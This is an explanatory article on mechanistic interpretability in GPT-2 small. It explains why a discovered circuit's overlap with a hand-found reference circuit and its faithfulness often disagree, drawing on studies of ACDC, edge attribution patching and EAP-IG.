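# Why overlap with a reference circuit and circuit faithfulness disagree

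## What do overlap and faithfulness each measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of this research is about circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers propose are responsible for one narrow behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments. Since 2023 they have also had programs that search for circuits automatically, but someone still has to judge whether a program has found the right circuit.

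Overlap and faithfulness are two common tests of a circuit. Overlap counts how many of the circuit's connections also appear in a previously published circuit for the same behaviour. To test faithfulness, researchers disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the network still behaves as it did before. The two tests often disagree about the same circuit, mostly because of how researchers compute them.

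### The model as a graph

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. It is much smaller than current models, but circuit researchers have studied it more than any other.

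The heads and MLPs are the nodes of the computational graph. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that every head and MLP takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to that total. So the input to any node is the embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier nodes, and a researcher can split this sum into its terms and treat each term as an edge. A head in the last layer therefore has a direct edge from a head in the first, even with ten layers in between.

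*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges. Each attention head has a query, a key and a value input. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. Each earlier node has one edge to each of these inputs, so it has three edges to each head. A head in the last layer comes after 144 other nodes (the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLPs), so it has 432 incoming edges. The total consists of 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final logits.

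Other graphs of the same model are possible. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for every head at each token position, so GPT-2 small has more than 580,000 edges on one-sentence prompts. Comparing two circuits edge by edge only makes sense if both come from the same graph.

### A task is a set of prompt pairs and a metric

Researchers always look for the circuit behind a particular task. A task consists of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a metric for the behaviour.

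The running example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They also found by hand the circuit of 26 attention heads that later work uses as its reference. A clean prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct continuation is "Mary". Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves no reason to prefer Mary to John. The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones. A difference of 3.80 makes "Mary" about 45 times as probable as "John", while a difference of 0.03 makes the two names almost equally probable.

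The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components patching finds. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that swapping signals between two prompts finds only the components that deal with the difference between them. The "Sally" prompt still calls for a name as its next word, so patching misses the parts of the model that detect that a name is due, because they behave alike on both prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* instead makes Mary the one who gives in the corrupted prompt. The right answer is then "John", and the corrupted logit difference is negative rather than near zero. The two experiments pose slightly different tasks, though both are called IOI.

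### Patching and ablation

An activation is any signal inside the model during a run, such as the output of one head. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another prompt. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and measures the resulting logit difference. If the logit difference falls sharply, that activation mattered, but if it barely changes, the activation probably did not matter, or something else made up for its loss.

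Overwriting a node's output changes what every later node receives. Overwriting an edge is more precise because only the node at the far end gets the substitute, and all the others still get the original.

Patching is a form of ablation, which means removing a signal to see what depends on it. The experimenter has to choose what to put in the signal's place.

Zero ablation replaces activations with zeros. This is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. Wang and colleagues note that later nodes may depend on a signal's average value as a kind of constant. Zeroing the signal removes that constant, which can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task.

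Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays the same, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would have kept that information.

Resample ablation replaces a value with the corresponding value from a single other prompt, usually the corrupted partner. The model does produce each substituted value, but the mixture of values from two runs may never occur naturally.

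### Running only the circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once. Hanna and colleagues do this edge by edge with resample ablation. Write z(u) for the output of node u in the current run and z′(u) for its output on the corrupted prompt. The model runs on the clean prompt, but the input to each node v is now

input to v = sum over all earlier nodes u of: z(u) if the edge u → v is in the circuit, z′(u) if it is not.

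With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary clean run, and with none, it is an ordinary corrupted run. A circuit edge carries whatever node u produces in the current run, which may differ from its clean-run output because u may itself have received partly corrupted input. Corruption upstream therefore spreads through the circuit, as it should in a test of whether the circuit can perform the task alone.

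In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compare this with the reverse set-up, in which the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and patches clean activations into the circuit. Information from the clean prompt can then spread along edges outside the circuit. Corrupting the complement on a clean run prevents this.

Many studies use a weaker test that keeps every outgoing connection of the selected nodes, not just the edges that the search identified. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this can make a circuit look more faithful than it is, since its components may rely on connections that the search never identified.

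### The faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the plain gap between the model's average logit difference and the circuit's. Later work mostly rescales, so that tasks with different metrics become comparable. Let b be the whole model's score on the clean prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted prompts, and m the circuit's score. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

On IOI, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 scores (2.29 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.60, which means it recovers about 60% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of formula, with the fully ablated model as the zero point.

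Subtracting b′ hardly matters on IOI, where b′ is close to zero, but it matters a great deal on other tasks. For a task where the model must name a capital city's country, Hanna and colleagues give baselines of 6.12 and −6.72. A circuit with no preference between the right country and the wrong one would score 6.72 / 12.84, about 0.52. So a circuit that scores about half may do half the task, or it may only have stopped giving the corrupted answer.

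Faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or above 1, so they aren't percentages. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit scores above 1 when it outperforms the full model and below 0 when it does worse than the fully ablated one. A score above 1 isn't a good sign, because a circuit can reach it by leaving out components that suppress the model's answer. Containing every component that matters, including those, is a separate property called completeness.

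Faithfulness also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the corrupted score is zero on two prompts, the model scores 4.0 and 0.1 on them, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 0.3. The ratios of circuit score to model score are 0.75 and 3.0, and their mean is about 1.88. Dividing the circuit's summed score by the model's gives 3.3 / 4.1, or about 0.80. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours this ratio of sums, partly because a prompt on which the model scores near zero can produce an extreme ratio even when the circuit has no serious fault.

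A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They report the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the circuits perform the task well, and the area between the curve and 1, which is larger when the circuits depart from the model's performance in either direction.

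### The overlap scores

Computing overlap requires only two lists of edges, with no prompts or ablation. Suppose the reference circuit has 100 edges, the discovered circuit has 200, and 80 edges appear in both. Precision is the share of discovered edges that belong to the reference, 80 / 200 = 0.40. Recall is the share of reference edges that the search found, 80 / 100 = 0.80. Jaccard similarity (intersection over union, or IoU) divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit, 80 / 220 ≈ 0.36. A search with an adjustable threshold produces many circuits, and researchers often summarize their overlap with the reference in a ROC curve.

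The same formulas work for nodes, but node overlap and edge overlap can be very different. Suppose the signal in one circuit goes from the input to head A, then to head B, then to the logits, while in another circuit A and B each connect the input to the logits separately. Both circuits contain the same heads, so node overlap is perfect. But they share only two of the five edges that appear in either circuit, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.4.

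The overlap expected by chance also differs between nodes and edges. Two random selections of 78 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs share 39 on average, for a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.33. Two random sets of 300 edges share about three, for a similarity of roughly 0.005. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore far above chance for edges but may be no better than chance for nodes.

### How the searches work

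GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible sets of edges, so no program can try them all. Three search methods appear repeatedly in papers on overlap and faithfulness.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC. The method starts with the full graph and works back from the logits towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the signal with its corrupted value, and compares the output with the full model's by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If this raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. Each test requires a new run of the model on the graph left by earlier removals, so the order of the tests can affect the result. If two heads do the same job and either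 would suffice, ACDC can remove the first and then keep the second, because removing both would raise the divergence too much.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate runs with an estimate. Nanda introduced the underlying approximation, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge. Let the loss L be the metric with its sign reversed, and let g(v) be the gradient of L with respect to the input of node v on the clean prompt, that is, how steeply the loss changes as that input changes. Then

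EAP score of u → v = (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v).

This score is the size of the swap multiplied by the slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges for a prompt pair. Syed and colleagues keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that edges that hurt performance count too. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit outward from the logits, always adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, because simply taking the top n edges tends to include nodes that connect to nothing.

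A slope is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is often a large one. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero and EAP gives the edge a score near zero. The full swap might still move the attention to another token. If the loss is KL divergence from the model's clean output, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and all its gradients there are zero. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the main error to the curvature that a straight-line estimate leaves out, and find most of that curvature in the network downstream of the patched component.

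EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, takes the slope at several points instead of one. The letters IG stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. Let x be the embeddings of the clean prompt and x′ those of the corrupted prompt. The method runs the model on m blends of the two and averages the gradients:

The EAP-IG score of the edge u → v is (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ g(v), where the sum runs from k = 1 to m and each g(v) is evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

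With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes about five times the compute. If the loss is flat at the clean end but changes on the way to the corrupted end, the gradient should be nonzero at some of the blends. KL divergence also becomes usable, since it is no longer zero away from the clean prompt.

### Structure and behaviour

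Overlap compares a circuit's structure with that of a reference circuit somebody identified earlier, and the calculation doesn't involve the model. Faithfulness compares the circuit's behaviour with the model's, without using the reference.

Overlap and faithfulness can disagree even in very simple circuits. If a reference circuit is a single chain of ten edges from the input to the logits, and a search finds only nine of them, precision is 1.0, and recall and Jaccard similarity are both 0.9. But faithfulness is 0, because the missing edge breaks the chain and no clean signal reaches the output. For the opposite case, Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two separate chains, each able to do the same job alone. If the reference records one chain and the search returns the other, the two share no edges, but the discovered circuit is perfectly faithful.

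## How is a discovered circuit scored against a hand-found one?

A discovered circuit's overlap with the reference depends on the search threshold. When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they also introduced a way to compare search methods without choosing one threshold for each, and several later studies have adopted it. They treated circuit discovery as a yes-or-no decision about each edge in the model and used a hand-found circuit as the correct answer.

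### The edge-recovery test

Conmy and colleagues used five reference circuits. Three came from earlier studies of language models. The other two came from tiny transformers that a program called tracr compiled from written instructions, so their circuits are known.

| Task | What the model does | Edges in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence | 1,041 |
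| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17 | 262 |
| Docstring | A four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function | 37 |
| tracr-xproportion | A compiled model computes the share of "x" tokens so far | 10 |
| tracr-reverse | A compiled model reverses a list | 15 |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues drew the IOI circuit as a diagram of groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to turn it into a list of edges. Where the diagram linked two groups, they linked every head in one to every head in the other. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. This gave 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in their graph of GPT-2 small, a graph slightly larger than the one Hanna and colleagues later used.

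Once every edge has a label, we can compute two rates for a discovered circuit. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the search kept. The false-positive rate is the share of the edges outside the reference that the search kept. On Greater-Than, for example, ACDC returned a circuit of 68 edges, all of them in the reference. Its false-positive rate was 0 and its true-positive rate was 68 / 262, or about 0.26.

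Each search gives one point on a plot, so the researchers repeat it at other settings to get more. For ACDC, they vary the threshold τ. They also compare ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to the task. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to train a mask over the model's components, with a penalty for each component kept, and the researchers vary that penalty. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient estimate much like the one in EAP and keeps the top k, so they vary k.

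Next, they drop every circuit for which the same method found another that is better on one rate and no worse on the other. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier. Conmy and colleagues join these points with "pessimistic" segments, which stay flat at the lower true-positive rate until the next point and then jump. Straight lines would credit the method with intermediate circuits that it never found.

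Suppose a search finds two useful circuits, one with a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a true-positive rate of 0.60, the other with 0.10 and 0.80. The pessimistic area under the curve (AUC) is 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.77. Joining the points with straight lines would give 0.87. A perfect search scores 1 under both methods. Random guessing scores about 0.5 if there are many points, but a search that returned only the empty graph and the whole graph would get a pessimistic AUC of 0. So a very low AUC may mean that the search produced few distinct circuits rather than that it ranked edges worse than chance.

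### ACDC against the older methods

Conmy and colleagues report these AUCs for ablations that replace signals with values from corrupted prompts. "Task metric" means the logit difference for IOI and Docstring, a difference in probability for Greater-Than, and the squared error of the output for the compiled models.

| Task and metric | ACDC, edges | SP, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, nodes | HISP, nodes |
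|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| IOI, task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| Greater-Than, task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
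| Docstring, task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.889 |
| tracr-xproportion, task metric | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| tracr-reverse, task metric | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC scores highest on all three language tasks. With the task metric, its edge score on IOI falls from 0.869 to 0.589, and HISP moves from last to first. On Greater-Than, ACDC's score drops below 0.5.

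Overlap and faithfulness disagree partly because a search can push the logit difference far above the model's own. Some of the IOI circuits in these experiments had logit differences over 15, against 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. A search that maximizes the logit difference favors removing components that lower it. The IOI reference includes some of these, the negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name, so removing their edges raises the logit difference but reduces overlap with the reference. ACDC never recovered these heads at any threshold when it optimized the logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

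The score depends just as much on the choice of ablation. When Conmy and colleagues replaced signals with zeros and kept KL divergence as the metric, ACDC's edge score on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.539, and SP's on Greater-Than fell from 0.806 to 0.163. HISP's scores hardly changed. On both compiled models, using zeros raised ACDC's score to a perfect 1.000.

Conmy and colleagues call ACDC the best method overall but acknowledge that it isn't robust. That seems fair for KL divergence on the language tasks. But they also count tracr-reverse among ACDC's wins, although HISP does much better on that task in their table. They also acknowledged their doubts about the reference circuits, and ran a separate experiment that didn't need them, plotting each circuit's KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges.

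### EAP overtakes ACDC, and falls behind again

Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues tested EAP the same way on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. They tried every possible number of edges to keep, and ran ACDC with KL divergence and, separately, with the task metric. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. Since EAP also takes far less compute, they concluded that it outperforms all previous methods.

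This result seems strange because EAP only estimates the patching effects that ACDC measures directly. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated fairly weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. EAP can still score well because the AUC depends only on the order in which edges enter the circuit. Doubling every score would not change the AUC, and even large errors need not lower it if reference edges still tend to come first. Syed and colleagues got better results on Docstring by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which suggests that EAP's ranking could be improved.

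Another team repeated the comparison and did not get the same ranking. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up ACDC by running most of the model at reduced numerical precision, and uses the AUC to check that this does not worsen the results. On IOI, it reports AUCs of 0.98 for the original ACDC and 0.71 for EAP with KL divergence, and 0.97 and 0.70 with the task metric. On Greater-Than with the task metric, EAP scored slightly higher than ACDC, 0.89 to 0.87.

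ACDC's AUC of 0.97 is hard to reconcile with the 0.589 that Conmy and colleagues had found for the same method on the same task, also using the logit difference. The IOI scores for SP and HISP are nearly identical in the two studies, so whatever changed affected ACDC specifically. Wang, Yang and colleagues rebuilt the datasets as ordinary text, which might explain part of the difference. AUCs from different papers are not comparable, and it would be rash to say on this evidence whether ACDC or EAP recovers the IOI circuit better.

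### Why a high AUC can go with low precision

Reference edges make up only about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI, so at a false-positive rate of 5%, a discovered circuit contains more false positives than there are reference edges.

Suppose a search recovers 90% of the IOI reference edges at a false-positive rate of 5%. It has found 937 of the 1,041 reference edges and kept about 1,594 of the other 31,882, so only 37% of the 2,531 edges in its circuit belong to the reference. The same two rates on Greater-Than would give the same point on a ROC plot, but the circuit would have 236 right edges and 1,633 wrong ones, for a precision of 13%.

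This is far better than chance, which would give 3% precision on IOI. But a researcher studying the circuit by hand would examine more wrong edges than right ones.

The AUC also covers many circuits that nobody would use. Ninety per cent of the horizontal axis lies above a false-positive rate of 0.10, where an IOI circuit contains at least 3,188 wrong edges, three times the number of edges in the reference. Conmy and colleagues doubted that circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges matter much for circuit discovery, yet most of the points on their curves came from such circuits.

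A precision-recall curve avoids this problem by plotting precision against recall, so that the number of wrong edges counts in proportion to the number of right ones. It can reverse a ranking. Imagine two searches on the IOI graph:

- Search A finds half of the reference edges without a single mistake, then picks the rest at random.
- Search B makes mistakes from the start, but reaches 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, and picks the rest at random.

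With straight lines between the points, B has a higher ROC AUC than A (0.90 against 0.75). A has the larger area under the precision-recall curve (about 0.54 against 0.21) because its precision is 100% up to 50% recall, while B's is only 23% up to 90% recall.

Search A is better for finding a small circuit that someone intends to interpret. Search B would make a good first pass before a slower method that removes its mistakes, which is roughly how Syed and colleagues combined EAP with ACDC. The ROC curve alone favours B whichever the purpose.

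### Every edge counts the same

In the IOI test, each reference edge contributes 1/1,041 of the recall. An edge that carries the answer from a key head to the logits therefore counts as much as an edge between a minor head and an early MLP, and missing either changes the AUC by at most 0.001.

The score weights every edge equally, but the way Conmy and colleagues built the list gives larger groups of heads more edges. Linking a group of four heads to a group of eight by one input each produces 32 edges, while linking it to a group of three produces 12. The larger group therefore has more influence on the score, even if its heads contribute less to the output.

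EAP scores vary widely among the edges of the reference circuit. Syed and colleagues grouped the IOI edges by the role of the head where each edge begins. Edges from the name mover heads, which write the answer, had mostly large negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from four earlier groups of heads had scores centred on zero. If EAP is even roughly right, the reference mixes edges with large effects and edges with small ones, and the AUC counts both equally.

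### Scoring nodes instead of edges

Researchers can also run the test on nodes instead of edges, and the best method may change. Conmy and colleagues found that HISP was the best of the three methods at recovering IOI edges with the task metric, but the worst at recovering IOI nodes.

SP and HISP choose nodes, and Conmy and colleagues then count every edge between two chosen nodes as part of the circuit. A search that picks exactly the right heads could still get a false positive for every edge between them that the reference leaves out. ACDC chooses edges, so a single stray edge is enough to add a wrong node to its circuit. Conmy and colleagues considered comparing nodes fairer to SP and HISP, but less appropriate for ACDC.

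Two papers from 2024 used these scores to promote new methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that its method had higher node and edge AUCs than ACDC, SP and HISP on the three language tasks, except that ACDC recovered the Docstring edges better. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses only node scores and finds that ACDC did no better than competing methods on any task, despite hours of computation.

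Comparing circuits by their nodes can greatly lower the score of a method that works on edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, compares each method's top 15 nodes with 15 heads from the IOI reference. ACDC found two of the 15, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.07, while EAP found nine. The toolkit's documentation attributes ACDC's low score to converting a variable-sized set of edges into a fixed number of nodes, not to the search itself.

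Large circuits can also inflate node scores. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of discovered circuits with each other instead of with a reference. Its two IOI circuits have a Jaccard similarity of 64.2% for nodes and 4.1% for edges. The circuits contain 68% and 73% of all the nodes, and two random selections of those sizes would have a node similarity of about 54%.

### Overlap scoring in 2025 and 2026

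Researchers have kept using overlap, usually next to a test of behaviour and often for IOI in GPT-2 small. They give several reasons.

The simplest reason to score overlap is continuity with earlier work. Wang, Yang and colleagues were modifying ACDC, so they used its original score, the AUC, to test whether a version that needed fewer computing resources would still find the same edges. Reducing the whole model to 8-bit precision cut ACDC's AUC on IOI from 0.98 to 0.53, about what guessing would achieve, while their selective version scored 0.96. Confusingly, they describe the AUC as a measure of faithfulness. They also cite the objection from Hanna and colleagues that overlap doesn't reliably predict faithfulness, and add the faithfulness score from that paper. It ranks the three versions in the same order, with 0.92 for the original, 0.85 for the selective version and 0.27 for the fully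 8-bit one.

Other papers check whether a new method reproduces circuits that people already accept. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to every head or edge, trains the model to preserve its output with as much noise as possible, and keeps the parts that tolerate the least. It first checks whether these parts match circuits from previous work. On the node-level ROC test, the method beat ACDC, SP and attribution patching on IOI but lost to ACDC on Greater-Than. The behavioural tests show the same pattern for small circuits of nodes, with a better logit difference on IOI and a worse result than ACDC on Greater-Than.

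*CircuitKIT* compares algorithms to check whether they find the same, correct circuit when the mechanism is already known. Mostly, they did not. The variant of EAP with the best overlap found ten of the 15 heads in the known circuit but scored only 0.22 for faithfulness under zero ablation. Another method scored 1.00 for faithfulness and found none of the 15. Choosing a method by either score alone would therefore mean choosing one that does badly on the other, although these are single runs on one task and the faithfulness score depends on the choice to ablate with zeros.

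*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) trains a mask that marks each node as unimportant, as mainly passing information along, or as transforming it. The paper calls the IOI circuit a reliable reference because researchers found and checked it by hand. It argues that recovering this circuit makes the method's other circuits more credible, especially on tasks that have no reference circuit.

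The score is the share of the IOI reference circuit that a method recovers when it may select 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes. The paper's method does better than most alternatives and about as well as activation patching. On a second task, in which GPT-2 completes a three-letter acronym, it recovers four of the eight heads in the published circuit.

A high score on the IOI measurement could come from a general preference for heads over neurons, without much ability to tell one head from another. Zheng and colleagues treat every MLP neuron as a separate node, so a search of GPT-2 small chooses among 36,864 neurons and only 144 heads, and the reference consists entirely of heads. Selecting all 144 heads and no neurons would recover 100% of the reference within the 200-node limit. Reporting precision, or the ranking among heads alone, would help distinguish a general preference for heads from an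 ability to pick the right ones.

Their other results also show that overlap may reveal little about how methods differ. Activation patching matched their method on recovery of the IOI heads. But when they ablated the discovered IOI circuits and left the rest of GPT-2 running, accuracy fell by 96% with their method and by 71% with activation patching, though the second figure varied widely between runs. On the acronym task, the drops were 98% and 55%. This ablation tests whether the model needs the circuit, not whether the circuit can work alone.

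The argument from credibility also depends on success on GPT-2 small carrying over to other models. Researchers can't use overlap to test this on models where nobody has found a circuit by hand, a limit Syed and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. When Wang, Yang and colleagues moved to larger versions of GPT-2, they reported KL divergence. Bian and colleagues reported the logit difference on GPT-2 XL, and Zheng and colleagues relied on ablation for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B.

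## Can a circuit match the reference and still be unfaithful?

A circuit can contain nearly every node of the reference circuit and still reproduce none of the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the IOI reference and ran it alone in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness was 0%, and that of the corresponding Greater-Than circuit was 51%.

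The IOI reference has 26 heads, so the circuit must have contained at least 24 of them. But when everything outside the circuit was corrupted, the model scored "Mary" above "John" by no more than it does on the corrupted prompts, where the two names score almost equally.

This complicates the earlier evidence for EAP. When Syed and colleagues scored the IOI edges with EAP, only six edges outside the reference had scores beyond ±0.25. EAP was good at picking out parts of the published circuit, but that didn't mean those parts could do the task.

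### What node overlap leaves out

The 90% criterion is easy to meet because it counts nodes, not edges. A head in GPT-2 small's last layer has 432 possible incoming edges, and the head counts as included if the circuit contains just one of them. If that edge leads to the head's value input, the query and key still come from the corrupted prompt, so the head may attend to the wrong token and copy the wrong name.

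The IOI reference also leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit could meet the criterion without containing any. Hanna and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the 0% circuit, but they note that the edge from the input to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer, is often crucial. Counting IOI heads can't reveal whether that edge is missing.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that a circuit's accuracy can depend heavily on its edges, even when its nodes stay the same. It used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. It tested each circuit with only the selected edges, and again with every edge leaving the nodes where those edges start. Adding the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the worst case, ACDC had chosen nodes that could do the task but left out most of the edges they needed.

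### Is high edge overlap any safer?

Hanna and colleagues don't report the faithfulness of a circuit with 90% of the reference edges. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result. They replaced a controlled number of randomly chosen edges in reference circuits with the same number of edges from outside the reference. They made 30 such circuits at each level of replacement and ran them with signals from other prompts on all the edges outside the circuit.

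Because the size is fixed, precision and recall are equal, and we can calculate the Jaccard similarity. The IOI column gives the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit's answer matched the full model's, and the Greater-Than column gives the share on which the circuit's answer was a valid year.

| Reference edges replaced | Precision and recall | Jaccard similarity | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
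| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 47.7% | 53.7% |

With 90% of the reference edges, the average IOI circuit still agreed with the model on 87% of prompts. That is far better than the 0% faithfulness of the circuit with 90% of the nodes, but agreement only requires the circuit to pick the same name as the model, while faithfulness also depends on how strongly the circuit favors that name.

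Accuracy falls faster as more edges are replaced. On IOI, replacing the first 5% lowers accuracy by about 4 points, the next 5% by 8, and the next 10% by 21. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%, so a circuit with 80% of the reference edges keeps only about a third of the reference's advantage over guessing, even though most researchers would call its precision and recall of 0.80 a good match.

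Random changes to a circuit probably do less damage than the errors of a real search method. Replacing a single IOI edge lowered the average only from 99.00% to 98.96%, so most edges matter little on their own. A random swap will usually leave the few important edges in place. But a search method can omit the same crucial edge every time, as EAP did on subject-verb agreement.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

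Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks. Activation patching is slow, but it measures what the other two approximate, so it shows how faithful the circuits would be if the estimates were exact.

They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores, and went up to 2,000 edges if none of the smaller circuits was faithful. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

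| Task | Example | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave …" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6; activation patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | EAP and EAP-IG trail activation patching up to 500 edges, but both pass 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a number above 41 | EAP is about 0.1 below EAP-IG at small sizes |
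| Capital-Country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP is at least 0.2 below EAP-IG at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task metric, though the size of the gap varied widely. On IOI, only EAP-IG of the two came close to activation patching, and only when it used KL divergence.

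Activation patching is also an imperfect standard, because it tests each edge separately and can miss edges that matter only in combination. On Hypernymy, its circuits did worse than the one from EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues were also wary of the EAP-IG circuit, because it may have scored well by leaving out heads that lower the model's performance.

Geng and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2026, giving every method as many edges as the reference. On IOI, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the model on 98.1% of prompts and EAP's on 90.5%. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG's circuits chose a valid year on 99.7% of prompts and EAP's on 95.8%. On an acronym task, where the circuits consisted of eight heads, EAP was slightly ahead, 84.3% to 83.0%.

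EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits, but they don't consistently overlap more with the reference circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits from both methods with the hand-found ones. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG had better precision and recall for both nodes and edges, but on IOI, the two methods recovered the reference edges about equally well.

### The missing edge in subject-verb agreement

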